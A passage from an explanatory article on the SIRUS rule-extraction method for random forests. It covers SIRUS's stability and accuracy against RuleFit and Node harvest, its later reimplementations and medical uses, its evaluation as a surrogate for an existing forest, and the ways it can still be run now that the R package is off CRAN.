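| RIPPER | 5 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| RuleFit | 23 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Random forest | | | 0.09 |

SIRUS is the only method near the top on both stability and accuracy. Its lead over BRL in stability is modest. BRL was more stable on seven of the 18 datasets where both ran, and a rank test gives a p-value of 0.08. But BRL's error is no better than a single tree's, and CBA's is worse. An appendix adds three older methods that were also unstable, with average stability of 0.27 for C5.0 and PART and 0.39 for FOIL.

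The high scores of BRL and CBA fit the argument for rule frequency. Both take their candidate rules from patterns that occur often in data with a limited set of values, much as SIRUS takes its rules from paths that occur often in trees with a limited set of cuts. Methods that build rules by greedy search or choose them by predictive fit score lower on average.

### Two runs on the same factory data

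When Bénard and colleagues ran each method twice on the SECOM semiconductor data, which has 590 measurements per item, SIRUS gave the same six rules both times, while RuleFit's two lists had no rules in common. SIRUS had an error of 0.30, compared with 0.29 for a random forest. Its stability in cross-validation was 0.72, meaning two folds share four or five of the six rules.

Node harvest produced 39 rules in one run and 37 in the other, and only one rule appeared in both lists with the same variables and cut points. When Bénard and colleagues limited Node harvest to six rules, its error rose from 0.32 to 0.39.

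Many of the differences between the two Node harvest lists are small. One rule from the first run covers items with a reading above 8.14 on sensor 60 and above 6.76 on sensor 334. The second run has the same rule with 8.08 in place of 8.14. Each rule covers 40 items, and they must be the same 40, since any reading above 8.14 is also above 8.08. Exact matching counts these as different rules, although an engineer would treat them as one. On a decile grid, the two rules would probably have had the same path.

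Sensor 60 also matters most in all the lists. It appears in about three fifths of the rules on each Node harvest list, half of the rules on RuleFit's first list and nearly a third of those on its second. It is also in the top rule from SIRUS. An engineer with any of these lists would look at sensor 60 early. But the lists differ on the other sensors and on where to set the limits, and an engineer would need those details to change the process.

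### Was the comparison fair?

The treatment of cut points favours RuleFit and Node harvest. Bénard and colleagues used decile cuts to measure the stability of these two methods, but measured their prediction error on the original data. The tables thus combine the stability of one RuleFit model with the accuracy of another, using the more favourable figure each time, whereas both figures for SIRUS describe the same model. Decile cuts nearly doubled the error of a random forest on the Machine data, so RuleFit might lose some of its lead in accuracy if it used them too.

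The tuning favours SIRUS, at least in regression. Bénard and colleagues chose its threshold to balance low error and high stability, whereas RuleFit's lasso penalty is set only to minimise error. A lasso tuned for both can become much more stable, as Yu found with her brain-imaging data. The regression tables don't show how much the same tuning would have narrowed the difference in stability between RuleFit and SIRUS.

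In classification, however, Bénard and colleagues tuned both SIRUS and Node harvest by looking for the smallest model with nearly the lowest error, without considering stability. SIRUS still averaged a stability of 0.73, compared with 0.44 for Node harvest, which is good evidence that its advantage does not depend on tuning for stability.

RuleFit is also at a disadvantage because its rules are longer. Of the 14 rules in its first SECOM list, 11 have three conditions, and each additional condition is another way two lists can differ. Limiting the rules to two conditions would probably have raised its score, though perhaps with a larger error on some datasets.

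The people who designed SIRUS also chose the datasets and ran the comparisons behind all of these results. They used 27 datasets and reported some results unfavorable to SIRUS, but a study by another group would add independent evidence.

### Independent use since 2021

Other groups have reimplemented SIRUS, extended it and applied it to medical data. None of the studies described here repeats the comparison of its stability with that of RuleFit and Node harvest.

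Huijzer and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their Julia version. They rate the stability of SIRUS as "High" in a summary table, based on the original proof. Their accuracy results support the original ones. On four two-class datasets, the original SIRUS had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.96, higher than a decision tree's each time. On Boston Housing, it explained 63 percent of the variance, compared with 74 percent for a decision tree and 70 percent for a linear model. The margins of error are wide, at 7 points for SIRUS and 11 for the tree, but SIRUS also trailed the tree on these data in the experiment by Bénard and colleagues.

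In the notes for a later release, Huijzer and colleagues attribute the Julia version's weak regression results to its random forest code. That cannot fully explain the Housing result, because the original software used a different forest and did about as badly.

The announcement *SIRUS.jl v2* lists uses of SIRUS by other researchers, including cancer subtyping and the selection of special forces. In medicine, *Early prediction of moderate-to-severe condition of inhalation-induced acute respiratory distress syndrome* used SIRUS to estimate the risk that a patient's lungs would soon fail badly. It presents ten rules from the R package at its default settings. Because the list's length was not tuned, its last rule may be about as frequent as the next candidate.

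Alatrany, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *An explainable machine learning approach for Alzheimer's disease classification*, checked their rules in another way, by comparing the variables SIRUS used with those chosen by a pattern-mining method and by SHAP and LIME, two tools that measure how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. Their database held 169,408 records of visits to Alzheimer's centres in the United States. SIRUS separated people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition using five variables: judgment, memory, orientation, community affairs and travel. All four methods picked the first four.

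Alatrany and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the rules are reliable. It does show that the choice of method matters little for the strongest variables, but all the methods used the same patients, so it does not show whether SIRUS would return the same rules from other patients. The four variables are also parts of the Clinical Dementia Rating, an established tool for detecting dementia, so their strong link with the diagnosis is unsurprising. The researchers could have fitted SIRUS to their second database, on which their classifiers performed well, and compared the two rule lists.

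Patelli, Golini and colleagues (2024), in *S-SIRUS*, adapted SIRUS to measurements from nearby places, such as air-quality stations. Nearby stations tend to have similar readings, so 141 stations provide less information than 141 independent cases. An ordinary forest ignores this correlation, but S-SIRUS uses a forest that accounts for it when choosing cuts and removes it from the responses before drawing bootstrap samples. The later steps are the same as in SIRUS.

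In simulations based on particulate pollution in Lombardy, S-SIRUS predicted better than SIRUS when the data were spatially correlated, and gave shorter lists when the correlation was strong. Spatial correlation matters for stability because the theorem and the usual cross-validation both treat cases as independent. If neighbouring stations have correlated errors, a pattern may recur in many bootstrap samples because of a chance local fluctuation that most of the samples contain.

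*SR4-Fit* (2026) reports Dice-Sorensen stability scores on six classification datasets over 30 trials. Its new method and RuleFit were the most stable on all six, while random forests and decision trees scored close to zero. But in the experiments by Bénard and colleagues, single trees on binned data averaged 0.51 and were more stable than RuleFit. Stability rankings evidently depend on how researchers prepare the data and count matching rules, so a method's rank in one study may not hold in another.

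### Conditions that help a rule return

The test with 50 rules shows that lengthening a list makes it less stable. Across datasets, though, length is a much weaker predictor of stability. The seven SIRUS classification lists with 20 or more rules have an average stability of 0.76, and the four with eight or fewer average 0.74. This is probably because instability comes from rules whose frequencies lie close to the threshold, so a dataset with 20 strong patterns can support a longer stable list than one with three. *MOSS* (2025), which describes SIRUS as a form of stability selection, gives 15 to 20 rules as the usual limit, but the purpose of that limit is readability.

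**Large samples.** The theorem predicts that stability rises with the number of cases, and the experiments show the same pattern. In classification, SIRUS has an average stability of 0.67 on the eight datasets with fewer than 400 cases and 0.77 on the other eleven. In regression, the corresponding figures are 0.71 and 0.81. These datasets differ in many other ways, so fitting SIRUS to increasingly large subsets of a single dataset would be a cleaner test.

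**Strong main effects.** A variable with a large effect of its own should be chosen for the root split of nearly every tree that considers it, whatever the resample. Bénard and colleagues did not vary the strength of effects to test this, but their single-tree results support it indirectly. On the Vote and Mushrooms data, pruned CART trees gave exactly the same rules in every fold. Trees are usually unstable, so one or two cuts must have been far better than the alternatives.

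SIRUS was less stable than the tree on both datasets, scoring 0.75 on Vote and 0.86 on Mushrooms. This is probably because its random subsets leave the best variable out of two thirds of the roots, so weaker variables enter the list, and their order changes more easily. A small tree can therefore be more reproducible when one effect dominates, although SIRUS predicted better on both datasets.

**Coarse cuts.** Continuous inputs need some grid, but it is unclear how coarse it should be for stability, because Bénard and colleagues varied the number of groups only to measure its effect on accuracy. The four classification datasets with only categorical inputs need no grid, and SIRUS's stability averages 0.80 on them and 0.71 on the rest. Two of the four are also among the largest datasets, which could explain the difference.

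*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the argument from whole rules to single conditions. It scores each rule by how much its conditions overlap with those of the other rules in the forest, ignoring the direction of the inequality. It prefers rules with high scores, on the reasoning that a rule made of common conditions depends less on the particular sample. This score would favor a rare pair of common conditions more than SIRUS does.

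**Few correlated inputs.** The argument for this condition is mainly arithmetic. Near-copies of a variable split the trees between them and can all end up below the threshold. The lowest SIRUS score in classification, 0.55, is consistent with this. It comes from the Sonar data, whose 60 inputs record echo strength in neighbouring frequency bands, but there are only 208 cases, so the small sample may be responsible. By contrast, SIRUS scored 0.86 on the Machine data, even though most of the inputs reflect how large and well equipped a computer is. Correlation seems to do little harm as long as every copy stays well above the threshold. Repeating the noise test with slightly altered copies of each variable, instead of shuffled ones, would show how much harm it does otherwise.

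## Can such a list explain a forest that already exists?

So far, the rule list has been fitted to observed responses and used instead of a forest. But a hospital or a lender may already use a random forest and want to know how it behaves without replacing it. SIRUS can also be used for this as a surrogate model, which is a readable model trained to reproduce another model's predictions.

### The same program with a different response

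The main function in the software manual *Stable and Interpretable RUle Set* (Benard, 2022) takes a table of inputs and a numeric response, and has no argument for an existing forest. To get a surrogate, the analyst only has to replace the observed responses with the forest's predictions. If the ozone level on some day was 30 and the forest predicted 22, a standalone list trains on 30 and a surrogate list on 22. In the surrogate, the two numbers in each rule are averages of the forest's predictions inside and outside the box, and the ridge weights bring the list close to the forest instead of to the recorded ozone.

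SIRUS then grows its own two-level forest on these predictions and never uses the trees of the first one. A frequency of 0.29 still means that 29% of the new trees contain the rule, but the original forest may not contain it at all. The two forests can also have different settings. With 100 variables, a forest that considers √p variables at each node tries ten, while SIRUS tries 33 by default. The strongest variable is then a candidate for the first cut in a tenth of the original trees and a third of the new ones.

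The two uses should also be judged differently. A standalone list should predict the outcome, whereas a surrogate should match the forest, including its mistakes. If a lender's forest relies on postcodes because of a quirk in the training data, a good surrogate will show that reliance, even though a good standalone model would not use postcodes.

Unlike a standalone list, a surrogate can be fitted without observed responses, because the forest supplies a prediction for each case. For example, an analyst could use ten thousand days of weather records that have no ozone readings. The stability theorem for SIRUS assumes unlimited data, and an analyst can get much closer to that with predictions than with measurements. However, the extra cases have to resemble the real ones, and the gain in stability applies only to one fixed forest. Retraining the forest on new data may change the list.

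### Twelve methods and two tests

In November 2026, Mairhöfer and colleagues published the broadest test of SIRUS in this role. They compared 12 methods for interpreting random forests on 11 simulations and 67 public datasets, with an ordinary decision tree fitted to the observed outcomes for reference. They repeated each simulation 100 times and used ten-fold cross-validation on the public datasets. They ran SIRUS only on the regression tasks, eight simulations and 28 datasets, with its defaults of ten rules and a depth of two. Like SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit learned from the forest's predictions and grew their own trees.

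The first test is how closely the surrogate's predictions match the forest's. For regression, the measure is the root mean squared difference between the two sets of predictions on test data, and it does not use the observed outcomes.

The second test measures how much the surrogate and the forest differ in the variables they use. For each tree, the score is the number of variables used by either the tree or the surrogate, but not both, divided by the total number of variables. The final score is the average over all the trees, and lower is better. For example, the published ozone list uses five of the nine weather variables. If a tree split on those five and also on humidity and wind speed, its score would be 2/9, or 0.22.

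This measure of structure is coarse because it ignores cut points, directions and combinations. A list in which ozone rises with temperature would score the same as one in which ozone falls as temperature rises. In a simulation with only two variables, ten methods had a perfect score simply because they used both.

### Regression results on real data

SLIM (Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models) was closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 datasets. It builds a small tree and fits a linear model in each terminal node, so it can follow a gradual trend that a rule list has to approximate with steps. A single linear model for the whole dataset was among the three closest methods on 14 datasets, but it was closer than SLIM on only three.

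The study counted only the splits in SLIM's models, which makes them look more compact than they are. On the Housing data, which has 13 inputs, a SLIM tree with four terminal nodes can have 56 coefficients and three cut points. A ten-rule SIRUS list has 20 outputs, ten weights, an intercept and about 15 cut points. Both take time to understand, although a reader can study one SIRUS rule at a time.

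The most representative tree, the one that differs least from the others in the forest, performed best on variable use, and SIRUS was the strongest alternative for regression. The tree's result is unsurprising because the researchers selected it by comparing which variables the trees split on and where, which is close to what the test measures. SIRUS's result is more informative because it had no access to the forest's trees.

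The representative tree also approximated the forest's predictions poorly. In the regression simulations, the three methods that use the forest's own trees tended to miss its predictions by more than the other methods did. These are the representative tree, ART (which builds a new tree to resemble those in the forest) and inTrees (which extracts rules from the forest's paths). ART and inTrees attach averages of the observed outcomes to their nodes and rules, and a single tree lacks the smoothing that comes from averaging many trees. A method can therefore use the forest's trees and still approximate its predictions poorly.

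Node harvest had the best average rank for variable use in the simulations, so it might have been a strong alternative to SIRUS. But its software returned results for only 13 of the 28 real datasets, and on one of those it failed in eight of the ten folds. The list of failed runs does not include SIRUS.

### What the simulations add

Simulations can show whether a surrogate relies on the variables that matter, because the true model is known. In one simulation, Y depends on X2, X3 and X4 when X1 is 1, and on X5, X6 and X7 when X1 is −1. SIRUS came closest to the forest's predictions. Its rules suit this problem because a rule with two conditions can use X1 to identify the subgroup and then split on one of the variables that matter in it.

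SLIM predicted the actual outcome best in the same simulation, so the best predictor and the best surrogate were different models even on data this simple. SLIM's form almost exactly matches the true relation, which is linear on each side of one cut on X1. The forest had only 200 training cases and probably learned a blurred version of that relation. A weighted sum of steps may resemble the blurred version more than straight lines do.

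Another simulation uses the design on which Friedman and Popescu tested RuleFit. Eight of its 100 variables affect the response. The table gives the median results of five methods.

| Method | True variables used (of 8) | Noise variables used (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Node harvest | 7 | 0 |
| SIRUS | 6 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 5 | 0 |
| Linear model | 8 | 22 |
| Representative tree | 8 | 92 |

SIRUS found 75 percent of the true variables and no noise variables. The representative tree used every noise variable, yet it matched the forest's variable use best, so the forest itself must split on noise, as deep trees do once they have used up the strong patterns. Omitting noise variables is a strength for someone studying the process behind the data, but a gap for an auditor who wants to know every variable that can affect the forest's output. Selecting rules by frequency will tend to leave out variables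 that the forest rarely uses, and ten rules cannot list everything anyway.

When all the effects were linear, the single linear model and GUIDE, another tree with linear models in its nodes, matched the forest's predictions best. SIRUS did well in that case only on variable use.

The hardest simulation for a greedy tree should be the one with Y = sin(2πX1) · sin(2πX2) plus noise. Neither variable has an effect by itself, so no first cut helps. Mairhöfer and colleagues report that SLIM came closest to the forest here and do not discuss SIRUS separately, though readers can plot its results in the study's online app. The case is milder than the one Blum and colleagues analysed because X1 and X2 are the only variables. Every tree has to start with one of them, and the second cut can then find much of the pattern. A good result for SIRUS here would not show that it can find such an interaction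 among dozens of variables.

### How far to trust the ranking

Mairhöfer and colleagues used the original papers' recommended settings or the software defaults instead of tuning the methods to each dataset. Many people use such tools this way, but it makes the length of the SIRUS lists arbitrary. Longer lists were usually more accurate in the experiments by Bénard and colleagues, so a longer surrogate would probably match the forest's predictions more closely. An analyst can tune the threshold as usual by giving the cross-validation function the forest's predictions, and the criterion then balances closeness to the forest against stability.

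The researchers only partly succeeded in giving every method a similar complexity. SIRUS used about 14 or 15 conditions in its ten rules, so four or five of the rules had two conditions if none dropped out. The researchers limited RuleFit to about nine conditions and linear terms in total, although it normally keeps many more. Its poor accuracy in this study, sometimes worse than predicting the mean, is therefore weak evidence of how RuleFit performs as people normally run it. Node harvest used up to 103 conditions, so its good results came from much longer lists.

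It is also unclear how large the trees were. The paper gives a minimum node size of 10 percent of the training cases, but the representative tree had up to 330 splits in a simulation with 1,000 training cases. If only nodes with at least 100 cases could split, at most ten nodes could split at each level, and 330 splits would take at least 33 levels. The trees were probably much deeper than the stated setting implies. This affects how to read the results, because ten rules will imitate a shallow forest more easily than a deep one.

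Data cleaning may have helped SIRUS on the computer speed data. The researchers removed cases whose outcome lay more than five interquartile ranges from the median, which cut the dataset from 209 computers to 202. The seven removed were probably the fastest machines, which are also a likely reason the decile grid did so badly on these data in the original experiments.

The researchers could have included SIRUS in classification. They left it out because its software needs a two-class outcome coded as 0 and 1, and only three of the datasets came in that form. But 19 of their 39 classification datasets have two classes, and recoding the labels would have made all 19 usable. An analyst could also give SIRUS the forest's predicted probabilities. According to Benard, the software fits a regression model whenever the response takes values other than 0 and 1, so the list would get fitted weights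 and could reproduce differences in risk that are lost in the predicted classes.

The results are also ranks, which don't show the size of the gaps between methods, so SLIM's 23 wins could reflect large or small differences.

Above all, the study did not measure stability across resamples. Mairhöfer and colleagues advise readers to choose the simplest stable model that performs about as well as the alternatives, but they leave the stability of explanations to future work. They fitted every method on ten folds of each dataset, so computing the Dice-Sorensen index would have taken little extra work, and their code is public. Stability, SIRUS's main claimed advantage, remains untested when SIRUS is used as a surrogate.

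Such a test would have to separate the effect of changing the surrogate's training cases from the effect of retraining the forest. If the forest stays fixed and only those cases change, the score measures the surrogate method alone, which is what an auditor of one deployed model needs. If the analyst retrains the forest on each resample, the score also includes changes in the forest, which is what a company needs if it retrains its model every month.

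### What a user can run now

CRAN, the main repository for packages of the statistical language R, removed Bénard and colleagues' sirus package on 15 January 2026. The last version, 0.3.3, dates from June 2022. The package failed to install when CRAN tried it on 7 January, and a copy of its download page shows a warning to fix its problems before 15 January.

The cause is a naming conflict in the C++ code, not a problem with the statistics. sirus defines a function called make_unique, and newer versions of the C++ standard library include a function with the same name. When CRAN compiled the package under the C++17 standard, the compiler could not determine which function some of the calls referred to. Specifying the intended function in each of these calls would probably fix the error. The file for regression forests compiled without errors, but R cannot install only part of a package.

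Nobody seems to have made the repair. In November 2026, Mairhöfer and colleagues still listed sirus as available only from the CRAN archive. CRAN also removed two other packages in their study after unresolved check problems, nodeHarvest on 20 June 2022 and inTrees on 12 January 2026. Of the four rule-list programs they compared, only pre, which implements RuleFit, is still on CRAN itself.

One of three ways to run SIRUS is to install version 0.3.3 from the archive, as the researchers did with R 4.3.0. Installation will probably fail with the same compiler error on a recent version of R, so an older version is safer.

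The second option is the Python port of the software by Bénard and colleagues. It handles regression and two-class problems and works like other models in scikit-learn, the most common Python library for machine learning. Its rule lists have closely matched those of the R package.

The third is SIRUS.jl, the Julia version by Huijzer and colleagues. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, lists 3.0.0 as the package's latest release. SIRUS.jl has weak regression results, so the Python port is the better first choice for a numeric response. Any of the three can produce a surrogate, since they need only a table of inputs and the forest's predictions.
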